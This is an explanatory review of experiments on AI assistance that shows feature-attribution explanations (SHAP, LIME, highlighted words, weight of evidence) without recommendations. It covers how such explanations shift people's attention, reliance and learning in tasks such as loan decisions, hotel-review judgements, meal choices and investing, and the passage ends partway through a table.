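# AI explanations without recommendations: does highlighting features redirect human attention?

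## Assistance that explains without recommending

Banks, hospitals, employment offices and other organisations use statistical models to help their staff decide about individual cases. A model takes in features, which are recorded facts about a case such as a patient's age or an applicant's income, and outputs a prediction, such as a risk score or a price. Some systems also make a recommendation, for example to refuse a loan or admit a patient. Modern models are often too complicated for anyone to follow from input to output, so computer scientists have developed methods for explaining single predictions. The most common are feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction.

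An explanation usually appears beside the model's prediction. In explanation-only assistance, it appears without the prediction, so people see which facts mattered to the model but have to reach the decision themselves. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, argue for a version of this in which people can check the relevant facts and combine them with private knowledge that the model lacks. Highlighting means making some features of a case more prominent than others. The argument depends on whether this draws people's attention to the features that matter and improves their decisions as a result. Highlighting may also draw attention away from the rest of the file, including facts the model never had.

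### One loan application in four formats

For example, a loan officer might have to decide on an application for a three-year loan of $12,000. The file lists the applicant's income, rent and savings, and shows eight months in the current job and two missed card payments in the past year. It also includes a letter from the applicant explaining the missed payments. The bank's model uses only two features, time in the current job (feature A) and missed payments (feature B), and predicts a 60% risk of default. The bank can present this information to the officer in four ways.

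| Format | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| No aid | The file |
| Prediction only | The file, and "predicted risk of default: 60%" |
| Explanation only | The file, with marks or bars showing that time in the job and missed payments mattered |
| Prediction with explanation | The file, the 60%, and the same marks or bars |

None of the four includes a recommendation for the officer. An officer who sees a 60% risk still has to decide how much risk the bank should bear, and at what interest rate. In many experiments, however, the prediction is also a recommendation. For example, if participants have to say whether a hotel review is genuine or fake, a model's prediction of "fake" gives them an answer to that question.

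Comparing explanation only with no aid isolates the effect of highlighting, because the two screens differ only in the marks and the officer has no risk figure to rely on. Comparing prediction plus explanation with prediction only shows what an explanation adds for someone who already has the model's answer, and any change may occur because the explanation makes that answer more convincing. A comparison of prediction plus explanation with no aid cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

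Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, are among the few who tested all four formats. They showed paid online workers comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and asked them to estimate, by choosing one of four bands, what share of other readers would call each comment toxic. Each format had 80 participants, who judged 48 comments apiece. The explanation was red shading over words and phrases, described to participants as an algorithm's attempt to highlight toxic content. Participants chose the right band for 54.4% of comments with no aid, 51.4% with the explanation only, 52.5% with the prediction only and 52.4% with both. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant. The researchers had deliberately picked comments on which the model did badly (it was right on 37.5%), so participants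 could not score well by copying its predictions.

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Unaided participants were right 51.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. Highlighting the ten most important words in a review, without showing the model's prediction, raised accuracy slightly. Showing the prediction alone raised it to 61.9%, and showing the prediction with highlighted words raised it to 72.5%. Highlighting therefore appears to add more than ten points when people see a prediction, but very little when they don't. However, the model was right on 87% of the reviews, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their scores. Carton and colleagues fairly raised this objection to such designs, and much of the ten-point gain may come from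 persuasion.

Other experiments cover only part of this comparison. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had participants decide with no aid, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation, but had no explanation-only group. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, included an "AI explanation only" design, but their explanations were written sentences about food, not feature attributions. Guo and Spiess's mathematical model uses a stricter sense of highlighting, in which the person sees only the highlighted features and has to guess the rest. Participants in the experiments by Carton and colleagues and by Lai and Tan could also read the unmarked text.

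### How a Shapley value shares out a prediction

The information the officer gets from the bars depends on how the software computes them. SHAP, one of the two most popular methods, uses an idea from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. It came into wide use after *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP.

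Here the features are the players, and the prediction is what they produce together. Imagine that the facts about the applicant arrive one at a time and that the prediction changes after each arrival. Credit each fact with the change that occurs when it arrives. The size of that change can depend on which facts are already in, so repeat the exercise for every possible order of arrival and take the average. This average is the feature's Shapley value. In symbols, the value of feature *i* is

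φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, v(S) is the prediction when only the features in the set S are known, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change that *i* makes when it joins S. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

In the loan example, suppose the predicted risk of default is 20% when neither feature is known, 30% when only A is known, 40% when only B is known, and 60% when both are known. The two features can be added in either order.

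| Order of arrival | Credit to A (time in job) | Credit to B (missed payments) |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 30 − 20 = 10 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| B, then A | 60 − 40 = 20 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

Time in the job receives 15 points and missed payments receive 25, which add up to the 40-point rise from 20% to 60%. Alone, time in the job adds 10 points and missed payments add 20, but together they add 40. The extra 10 points come from the interaction between the two features, and the Shapley value splits them equally.

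An officer probably wants to know what the risk would be if a fact were different, and neither number shows that. Removing A from the complete file lowers the prediction from 60% to 40%, a drop of 20 points, not 15. Even then, the 40% is the prediction with A unknown, not the prediction for an applicant with ten years in the job. The 15 also doesn't mean that a short time in the job causes default. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that most attributions describe associations, and that a causal reading needs assumptions that hardly anyone states.

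Most models need a value for every feature, so when the software treats a feature as unknown, it has to fill in a value, generally an average over other applicants. There is more than one way to take that average, and when features are correlated, the different ways give different Shapley values and can distort the ranking of features.

### Adding the bars back up

In the loan example, the starting value plus all the attributions equals the prediction, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. For this applicant, 20 + 15 + 25 = 60. An officer who knows the starting value and sees signed bars, which show the direction and size of each contribution, can therefore calculate the prediction even if the bank hasn't printed it. The starting value is the same for every applicant, so the officer needs to learn it only once.

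Even when the starting value is left off the screen, "explanation-only" SHAP may be a prediction in another form, because the bars still add up to the difference between this applicant's predicted risk and the average. An applicant whose bars add up to +40 has a higher predicted risk than one whose bars add up to +10, so the officer could sort applications by predicted risk without seeing any risk figures.

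The *waterfall plot*, a standard SHAP chart, makes even the addition unnecessary because it runs bar by bar from the average output to the output for the case. A designer who wants an explanation-only format has to remove both of those values. When a model has more features than fit on the chart, the chart combines the smallest ones in a single row at the bottom, according to SHAP's documentation, so the bars still account for every feature. The units are a more serious obstacle to working out the prediction. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular modelling package, the bars are by default in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) instead of percentage points. A risk of 20% is −1.39 on that scale and a risk of 60% is 0.41. Few loan officers would do the conversion, though they could still see which side outweighs the other. Only experiments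 can show whether people add up the bars at all.

LIME, the other popular method, produces similar-looking bars in a different way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. The software makes many altered copies of a case, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and keeping only a limited number of features. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. Sneezing and headache count for the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. LIME attributions thus have signs as well, but Lundberg and Lee showed that with the usual settings they need not add up to the model's prediction, so a reader can infer the prediction's direction from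 them more reliably than its size.

Unsigned highlights reveal less. If the officer's screen only highlights time in the job and missed payments in yellow, the marks alone don't show whether the risk is high or low. Lai and Tan left the signs off their highlighted words for this reason. How much an unsigned mark conceals depends on what the officer already believes about the feature. Missed payments obviously suggest a higher risk, but the direction is much less obvious for a feature such as age.

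*Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) tested signed and unsigned highlights on the same hotel reviews. After a short tutorial, groups of 80 people judged reviews with no aid, with unsigned highlights in shades of blue, or with signed highlights, which were green for words that pointed to a genuine review and red for words that pointed to a fake. Further groups saw both the signed highlights and the model's prediction. Unsigned highlights made no significant difference to accuracy. Signed highlights raised it from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the prediction brought no significant further gain. Participants may have inferred the prediction from the colours, since the model is likely to classify a review full of red words as fake. Or they may have learned something useful about each word. The accuracy figures fit both explanations, so the signed-highlight group is a doubtful example of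 people deciding without a prediction.

Even unsigned highlights can hint at the model's prediction. When a model selects which words to highlight, the pattern of highlights can encode the predicted class, for instance through their position in the text. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls such cases "Trojan explanations". Carton and colleagues' experiment contained a simpler clue. Comments that the model scored as harmless had little or no red highlighting, which hinted at the hidden prediction. Participants seem not to have used this clue. Their answers matched the prediction 43.2% of the time with no aid and 43.6% of the time with highlights alone.

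A subtler problem arises when software favours features that support the predicted outcome, as SHAP and LIME can. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) prove that such explanations can make the predicted outcome look more likely than it is. They imagine a clinician at the start of a shift who has time to read only the highlighted parts of a patient's notes. The model puts the patient's risk of death at 52%. If the highlights cover only the passages that point towards death, the clinician misses the evidence for survival and may think the risk is much higher than 52%.

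### Eyes, decision weights and stated reasons

The clinician's case depends on what a person attends to, and researchers use "attention" for different things that do not always occur together. In its most literal sense, attention is where the eyes go, and an eye-tracker records which parts of a screen people look at, in what order and for how long. If the officer spends more time on the missed payments once they are in yellow, and less on the applicant's letter, then highlighting has moved the officer's gaze. But the time spent looking at a fact does not show how much it affected the decision. The officer may study the missed payments for several seconds and conclude that the letter explains them, or may glance at the income and base the decision on it. A long look can mean that the officer finds a fact important or merely confusing.

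Attention can also mean a feature's decision weight, which is how strongly the feature is associated with a person's decisions. Researchers usually estimate it by regression. Suppose the officer approves 70% of applicants with clean payment records and 40% of otherwise similar applicants with missed payments, a gap of 30 points. If the gap widens to 45 points when the AI highlights missed payments, the decision weight of that feature has increased. A bank would care more about decision weight than about eye movements, since it concerns the decisions themselves. However, estimating it takes many cases, and it doesn't show how the officer reached those decisions.

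Decision weights are especially easy to misread when attributions are signed. A loan officer can add up the bars, get 60% and refuse the loan without thinking about any one feature. Over a hundred applications, that officer's decision weights will look much like the model's. A shift in decision weights under signed SHAP bars may therefore reflect copying.

The errors in Carton and colleagues' experiment show how hard it is to infer where people looked from how they answered. With highlights alone, participants more often chose too low a band of toxicity (35.3% of all answers, up from 27.6% with no aid) and less often chose too high a one (13.3%, down from 17.9%). The researchers suggest that people concentrated on the red text and did not consider the rest, which sometimes held evidence of toxicity. That is plausible, but the experiment did not track eye movements, and participants may equally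 have read every word and taken the absence of red as reassurance. Highlighting would also produce this shift in errors if it simply made people more reluctant to rate anything as toxic.

Researchers can also ask people what they used. In an interview study reported in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, 16 engineering graduate students gave a reason aloud before each judgement. Some recited words they had memorised from the tutorial. One went by the length of the review, which no highlighted word could have suggested and an eye-tracker would have had trouble detecting. Stated reasons can therefore reveal rules that the other measures miss, but they can also be invented. All 12 students who had studied highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as genuine or fake, and they made up explanations to remember them. Having to state a reason may also change how a person decides.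 In Lai and Tan's exit survey, only about 42% of participants correctly estimated how well they had done, and about 40% thought they had done worse than they had. The question was about scores rather than features, but people who can't tell how well they did may also have a poor idea of how they made their decisions.

Bauer and colleagues measured decisions and beliefs separately because one can change without the other. A loan officer may give more weight to missed payments while the explanation is on screen and still hold the same view of what makes people default. The officer's view may also change, in which case the effect can continue after the explanation is gone.

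### Too much reliance, too little, and explanations left unread

A shift of attention is welcome only if the model was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an example of over-reliance. Participants followed an AI prediction more often when it came with a written explanation than when they saw it alone, and a substantial part of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

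One of Lai and Tan's groups showed under-reliance. Its participants saw the model's prediction for every review and were told that the model was about 87% accurate. They would have scored 87% by accepting every prediction, but they scored 74.6%. Since rejecting a prediction lowers the score only when the prediction is correct, they must have rejected correct predictions in at least 12 of every 100 judgements.

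Both definitions assume that a person sees advice they can accept or reject, but a system that shows only an explanation gives no advice. The nearest equivalent is to compare people's decisions with the hidden prediction, as Carton and colleagues did. Agreement alone proves little, because a person and a model can reach the same answer independently. An officer who refuses the loan after seeing two lines highlighted in yellow may have been about to refuse it anyway. Most studies in Raees and Papangelis's review address this by having participants decide in steps, so researchers can see which answers changed.

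Under-use of explanations, where a person skips an explanation, avoids it or fails to apply it, is a separate problem that can occur in any format that includes one. The set-up in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) makes one form visible. Participants predicted whether university students would complete their studies or drop out, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and then gave a final answer, while the researchers logged how long they took. Someone who confirms their first answer within a second of the explanation appearing has not read it, and that is under-use even if the answer is right.

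## Meal choices with an explanation and no recommendation

When an AI gives a recommendation with an explanation, people can accept the recommendation and ignore the explanation. Gajos and Mamykina tested whether removing the recommendation makes people use the explanation. In their online experiments, participants compared pairs of meals with help from a simulated AI, which in one design gave a relevant fact about food without recommending a meal. The researchers measured how well participants chose with this help and later without it. They treated later improvement as a sign that participants had thought about the explanation, since people seldom learn from information they process superficially.

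### The avocado question

In each question, participants saw pictures and descriptions of two meals and chose which contained more carbohydrate, fat, protein or fibre. The answer depended on one nutrition concept, for example that avocados are high in fat. Participants answered 24 questions in shuffled order, three different ones on each of eight concepts. The first question on a concept was a pre-test of what the participant already knew. The second came with the help that the researchers were testing. The third, the post-test, came with no help, so a higher score than in the pre-test suggests that the participant had learned the concept.

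Gajos and Mamykina ran three experiments, one for each of three AI designs. All three also included the same two baselines, in which participants got no help until they had answered. Suppose the second question on avocados asks whether an avocado sandwich or a tomato sandwich contains more fat. This is what a participant would see in each design:

| Design | Before the final answer | After the final answer |
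|---|---|---|
| Minimal feedback (baseline) | The two meals | "Correct" or "Not quite" |
| Explanatory feedback (baseline) | The two meals | "Correct" or "Not quite", and "Avocados are a significant source of fat" |
| Recommendation and explanation (experiment 1) | The two meals, a suggestion to pick the avocado sandwich, and the sentence about avocados | No feedback |
| Update (experiment 2) | The two meals; then, once the participant has given a first answer, the suggestion and the sentence, with a chance to switch | No feedback |
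| Explanation only (experiment 3) | The two meals and the sentence about avocados | No feedback |

Each participant experienced the AI design and both baselines, with different concepts randomly assigned to each condition. The instructions described the AI as an experimental "Meal Assistant" that was usually, but not always, right, although it was in fact always right.

The researchers scored improvement as a share of the improvement possible. A participant who goes from 50% in the pre-test to 75% on the assisted questions has gained 25 of the 50 points available and scores 0.5. If a participant does worse, the formula divides the drop by the pre-test score. Improvement on the assisted questions measures the immediate benefit of the help, and improvement on the post-test measures learning. Because the eight concepts are spread over three designs, each person's score is based on only two or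 three questions, so only the averages mean much.

| AI design | Immediate benefit: AI / minimal feedback / explanatory feedback | Learning: AI / minimal feedback / explanatory feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation (251 people) | 0.341 / 0.167 / 0.158 | 0.206 / 0.189 / 0.325 |
| Update (268 people) | 0.391 / 0.110 / 0.178 | 0.121 / 0.157 / 0.354 |
| Explanation only (221 people) | 0.422 / 0.158 / 0.144 | 0.342 / 0.138 / 0.320 |

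All three AI designs helped people choose better at the time, but only the explanation-only design taught them significantly more than minimal feedback did. Participants learned about as much from it as from explanatory feedback, which earlier research had shown to teach the same material effectively. People improved a little even with minimal feedback, so the extra learning from the explanation is about 0.2 rather than the full 0.342. By the usual conventions, this is a small to medium effect.

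Gajos and Mamykina then repeated the third experiment with new participants and again found every significant difference from the original. The paper reports 300 participants for this replication in the introduction but 270 in the results. The correct figure is probably 300, because the counts by recruitment source and by gender both add up to it.

The benefit varied with "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, which participants reported in a short questionnaire. In the two experiments combined, people who scored high on it learned more from the explanation alone (0.388) than people who scored low (0.255). The two groups did not differ significantly in either baseline. Leaving out the recommendation may therefore be most helpful to people who would have thought hard anyway.

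### Does the missing answer explain the learning?

Gajos and Mamykina think people learned from the explanation alone because they had to work through it to get any benefit. Someone who reads that avocados are a significant source of fat still has to find the avocado in the pictures and connect it to the question. When a recommendation is also on screen, they can answer without using the explanation. The idea came partly from research on navigation aids. In one experiment Gajos and Mamykina cite, people who could see their location on a map found their way equally well with and without arrows showing them where to turn, but they learned more about the area without the arrows.

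The results of the update design support this account. Participants had to think about the question and commit to an answer before they saw a recommendation with an explanation, but they still learned no more than with minimal feedback.

Participants learned a good deal from explanatory feedback, even though they read the sentence about avocados after they had answered and no longer needed it. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may read feedback on their own performance more carefully than optional advice, or take information from human experts more seriously than the same information from an AI. Needing an explanation to reach an answer is probably one of several reasons people read it.

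Each AI design was also tested in a separate experiment, so there is no direct comparison between them. The claim that people learn more without a recommendation rests on a significant difference from the baseline in one experiment and the lack of one in another. The participants also differed, since most in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers and most in the third were paid online workers. This is less worrying because the replication used only volunteers, and they learned just as the paid workers had.

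The screens also emphasised different things, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in attention. Green arrows pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design, but to the recommended answer in the other AI designs. Gajos and Mamykina reply that the arrows can't have mattered much, because explanatory feedback taught people well without any visual emphasis. That result shows that people can learn from an explanation without arrows, but not what they would have learned in the first experiment if the arrows there had pointed to the explanation.

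The Meal Assistant's perfect accuracy matters mainly for the immediate benefit. With two meals and one relevant fact, most people can work out which meal the AI favours, so the explanation is close to a recommendation. Anyone who followed it would have been right every time. The experiment can't show what happens when the fact points to the wrong meal, which Gajos and Mamykina list as a key limitation.

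The sentence about avocados is also very different from a SHAP chart because it states a general truth that people can reuse the next time they see an avocado. A SHAP bar applies to a single case, so the reader has to guess whether the same feature would matter in the next one, and why. The explanation also contained only the fact that separated the two meals, while a SHAP chart may cover dozens of features. These experiments are good evidence that people can use and learn from a short, true and relevant explanation given without a recommendation, but much weaker evidence about feature attributions.

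### Highlighted words instead of facts

The highlighted words in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment are closer to a feature attribution, and they raised accuracy slightly when shown without a prediction. One group saw ten words highlighted in a single colour, and another saw them in shades of blue, darker for words that carried more weight in the model. Both groups did significantly better than unaided participants, but the shading made no significant difference. A third group got two similar reviews to compare, one genuine and one fake, instead of highlights, and did not do significantly better than unaided participants.

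Even the small gain may not have come from the highlights alone, because they showed people which words to notice but not what those words suggested about a review. Before the main task, every participant judged three training reviews in the same format and then saw the correct answers. One of the fakes had many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant later said they had looked for reviews with the most "My's" and "I's". Lai and Tan concede that there might have been no improvement without the training reviews.

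The exit survey gives another reason for doubt. In the two groups that saw highlights without a prediction, participants who found the highlights useful scored no higher than those who didn't. In five of the other six groups that got help, participants who found the help useful did score higher, although the difference was significant in only three.

In the meal experiments, "Avocados are a significant source of fat" identifies an ingredient and makes it obvious which answer that ingredient supports. Highlighting the word "my" doesn't show whether it suggests a real guest or a fake one. Most people don't know, and they can't work it out by thinking harder. If people learn by working from an explanation to an answer, the explanation has to give them enough information to do so.

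### Evidence for and against each option

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more ambitious way of withholding the recommendation, called "evaluative AI". The system provides evidence for and against each option a person is considering, and the person weighs it. Feature attributions are one possible source of that evidence. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be better in some applications, such as decisions made at large scale. Two experiments published in 2024 tested the idea, with different results.

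Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each participant assessed 12 houses from six features, including age, location and quality of construction. The model was right about half of them. For each feature, the software calculated a "weight of evidence", the logarithm of

P(feature value | price band) / P(feature value | any other band)

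If 60% of high-priced houses have excellent construction and only 15% of other houses do, the ratio is 4. The logarithm of 4 is positive, so excellent construction counts as evidence for a high price. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so the feature counts as evidence against a high price.

One group saw the model's predicted price band and the evidence for it. The explanation-only group saw the same evidence without the band. A participant might learn that the location counted in favour of the predicted band and the age of the house against it, but not which band that was. The third group, which tested evaluative AI, could look at the evidence for all three bands.

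The explanation-only group made no better decisions than the group that saw the prediction. Le and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The groups scored 0.30 and 0.29. People without the prediction followed the model less often when it was wrong, but they also departed from it more often when it was right (41% versus 18%). Le and colleagues asked a separate sample of 95 people to write down their reasons. People who saw only the explanation often ignored the evidence and relied on the facts about the house and their own knowledge. The researchers suggest that this is why their results differ from those of Gajos and Mamykina, whose explanations were much more clearly linked to the answer.

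That is a convincing reading, but the experiment had no group without AI help, so we cannot tell whether the evidence changed people's judgements of the houses at all.

The evaluative AI group did best, with a Brier score of 0.27. However, these participants could probably work out the model's prediction. The training data contained equal numbers of low-, medium- and high-priced houses, so the model's prediction was the band with the largest total weight of evidence. This could mislead people, as it did for one house where all the evidence for a medium price was positive and there was strong evidence against a high price. Every participant who explained their choice in this format picked medium, but the correct answer was high. Evidence for every option can therefore act as a prediction, as signed SHAP bars can.

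Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, included the missing control group and used SHAP. The 375 participants, all in Germany, each read 20 facts about four people and estimated the probability that each person's net income was above the median. They received bonus payments for accurate estimates. The evidence-only group saw SHAP bars for and against a high income, side by side, with a written version underneath. The evaluative AI group could open the same evidence by pressing buttons. Two other groups saw the model's predicted probability, one with the evidence and one without.

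| Group | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per decision | Features named per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.200 | 41 | 3.08 |
| Prediction only | 0.173 | 41 | 2.01 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 | 1.69 |
| Prediction and evidence | 0.201 | 57 | 1.89 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 | 1.59 |

The differences in Brier score were not statistically significant. Compared with no aid, SHAP evidence without a recommendation made people about 15 seconds slower per decision and not measurably more accurate. This doesn't rule out a small benefit, because Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect medium-sized effects. There was also little room for improvement. The model scored 0.178 on these cases, so someone who copied it exactly would barely have beaten the average unaided participant.

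The last column is especially relevant to attention. When participants described afterwards how they had made their decisions, those with any form of AI help named fewer features. In the evidence-only group, 59% named at least one, compared with 92% of unaided participants. This is weak evidence that the SHAP bars narrowed people's attention, because the group that saw only a prediction also named fewer features, and nothing on its screen singled any out. People may have used part of their answer to talk about the AI, as half of the evidence-only group did. Kornowicz also found no major differences between the groups in which features people named, so there is little sign that the bars moved attention from some facts to others. Showing the evidence-only group all the evidence on both sides was a weak form of highlighting, because only the length of its bar made one feature more prominent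 than another.

Giving people control over the evidence didn't help either. Of the 91 participants in the evaluative AI group, 57 opened evidence in every round, yet the group had the worst average score, though the difference wasn't significant. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, which may partly explain their better result. Their task and the form of their evidence were also different.

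### How much evidence is enough

Accuracy can stay the same even when the kind of mistakes people make changes. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some sets included words that suggested a false theme. Three of the five groups got a recommendation from an AI that was 70% accurate. A fourth group could explore evidence and uncertainty but got no recommendation, and the fifth had no AI.

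The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two parts of a judgement. Sensitivity is the ability to tell real themes from false ones. The criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs before saying yes. If H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share to a position on the normal curve, then

sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

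criterion = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 10% of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a criterion of 0.64. Someone who accepts 69% of real themes and 22% of false ones is about as good at telling them apart, with nearly the same sensitivity, but is much more willing to say yes, with a criterion of only about 0.14.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the criterion did. Compared with people who had no AI, it was 0.19 lower for people who saw a recommendation and 0.34 lower for people who also saw an explanation. It was 0.09 lower for people who saw evidence but no recommendation, which was not a significant change. Benk and Miller conclude that people keep their own standard of evidence when the AI doesn't recommend an answer. The results fit that conclusion, but the drop of 0.09 is about half the drop with a recommendation,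 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.06, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

People shown only the evidence also took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those shown only a recommendation. Their sensitivity improved the most between the practice trials and the later ones, as one would expect if they engaged more with the task. But every group improved, and sensitivity did not differ significantly between groups overall.

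Taking extra time is a serious drawback in an emergency. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) compares three kinds of support for time-critical medical decisions: no AI, AI-synthesised information, and the same information followed by a recommendation. In 134 of the 408 decisions in the recommendation format, participants chose an answer and moved on before the recommendation appeared, so in effect they used the information alone. Participants ranked both kinds of AI support as more effective than none, but these rankings measure opinion rather than the quality of decisions.

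### Learning with the recommendation on screen

Gajos and other colleagues later tested explanation-only assistance and full recommendations in the same experiment. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. Unlike the Meal Assistant, this AI was sometimes wrong, and when it was, its explanation was true but unhelpful. For someone who wanted to become more flexible, for example, the explanation might be that running maximises the intensity the person can manage.

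The researchers collected decisions from 142 people, who got no help, an explanation only, a recommendation with an explanation, or help on request. They then used reinforcement learning, a method that learns from results which action works best, to choose the type of support for each situation. When the aim was for people to learn, the software chose explanation only and help on request more often for people with a low need for cognition than for those with a high one. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the meal experiments, where people with a high need for cognition gained more from an explanation alone.

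A later experiment with 964 participants included a group that always got an explanation only. Participants who received help tuned for accuracy made better decisions than this group. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the software had information about when the AI was wrong and could withhold the AI's help. For learning, Buçinca and colleagues report only that tuned help did at least as well as the fixed formats. They attribute the difficulty of improving learning partly to a lack of formats that reliably do so. Explanation only was one of their formats, so the strong result with meals evidently did not lead to a reliable way to improve learning.

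The wording of an explanation may matter as much as the absence of a recommendation. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, gave 628 participants a harder version of the exercise task, with seven options. Every group with AI help saw a recommendation, so the study did not test explanations alone. Some participants got an ordinary explanation, which listed everything in favour of the recommended exercise. Others got a contrastive explanation, which covered only the differences between the recommended exercise and the one most people would probably choose.

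In one case, a retired woman of 62 wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation covers intensity, goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation starts from resistance training, which a model trained on earlier participants' unaided choices had predicted as the popular choice. According to this explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

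Participants took a test without help before and after the main task. Adjusted for first-test scores, the average score on the second test was 47% after contrastive explanations, 39% after ordinary ones and 32% with no AI. The difference between contrastive and ordinary explanations was significant. Decisions during the main task were about equally accurate with both. The score was 41% when the contrast was with a randomly chosen exercise, which suggests that addressing a mistake people are likely to make helps, though the difference from 47% fell just short of significance. Contrastive explanations did not reduce reliance on wrong advice.

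These results weaken the case for withholding recommendations to make people learn. People can learn even when they are shown the answer, if the explanation addresses what they would otherwise have got wrong. The avocado sentence did this too, because it gave the one fact that separated the two meals. Some of the apparent effect of removing the recommendation may therefore have depended on how well the explanation was chosen.

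People may even learn without an explanation. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, one group of novices practised on scans with an AI that gave the location of each nodule and the probability that it was malignant, but not the diagnostic features behind that probability. When they later judged cases unaided, they did better than novices who had trained without AI. The paper compares this with how a machine-learning model learns from labelled examples. Seeing many scans with good probability estimates may be enough for a person to learn the pattern.

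The features may still have affected what kind of judgement people developed. Novices who had practised with fuller AI help had far fewer errors in common and kept a greater variety of approaches after the help ended. Those who had seen only locations and probabilities became more accurate individually, but their errors overlapped more. This overlap is a loss for a hospital that relies on second opinions, because a second doctor who makes the same mistakes as the first adds little.

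## Lenders and estate agents who saw which features mattered

Bauer and colleagues measured how much weight people gave to each feature before, during and after they had help from an AI, whereas the experiments on meals, house prices and incomes measured how well people decided or what they learned. In one experiment, members of the public decided whether to invest money with strangers, and in the other, property professionals estimated the asking prices of real apartments. The explanations always came with a prediction, so neither experiment shows the effect of an explanation alone.

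### Ten facts about each borrower

For the investment experiment, the researchers recruited 607 people online. In each round, a participant read ten facts about a borrower and chose whether to keep 10 units of money or invest them. If the borrower repaid, the participant finished the round with 20 units, and otherwise with nothing, so investing made sense whenever the borrower was more likely than not to repay. The borrowers were students at a German university who had decided in an earlier study whether they would repay someone who trusted them with money.

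The facts were the borrower's gender, whether they had younger or older siblings, and their competitiveness, patience, openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Bauer and colleagues chose them partly because they expected few participants to have strong views on how these traits relate to repayment.

Participants began by judging ten borrowers without help. They then judged 20 new borrowers while seeing a model's prediction of whether each would repay. The model was right about 69% of the time. For 301 participants, the screen also showed a LIME bar for every trait. The bar was green if the trait counted towards repayment and red if it counted against it, and longer bars meant the trait counted for more. Finally, everyone judged the original ten borrowers again, in a new order and without help. Nobody found out during the study whether a borrower had repaid.

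The researchers used regression to estimate decision weights. For example, a weight of −4 on competitiveness means that participants were 4 percentage points less likely to invest in a borrower who was one standard deviation more competitive but otherwise the same.

Comparing people's weights before and during the AI help would not isolate the effect of the bars, because the prediction arrived at the same time and participants had also had some practice. The 306 participants who saw only predictions went through both of those changes too. Bauer and colleagues therefore subtracted one group's change from the other's:

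effect of explanation = (change in weight with prediction and explanation) − (change in weight with prediction only)

In the explanation group, the weight on competitiveness went from −3.5 to −9.6, a change of −6.1. In the prediction-only group, it went from −3.9 to −2.0, a change of +1.9. The difference between the two changes is −8.0, or −8.4 in the full regression, which includes further controls. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way if neither had seen the bars.

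### Which weights moved

These are the weights on three of the traits, from the online appendix by Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz:

| Trait | What participants saw in the assisted rounds | Weight before | Weight with AI help | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | Prediction only | −3.9 | −2.0 | −4.4 |
| Competitiveness | Prediction and explanation | −3.5 | −9.6 | −8.7 |
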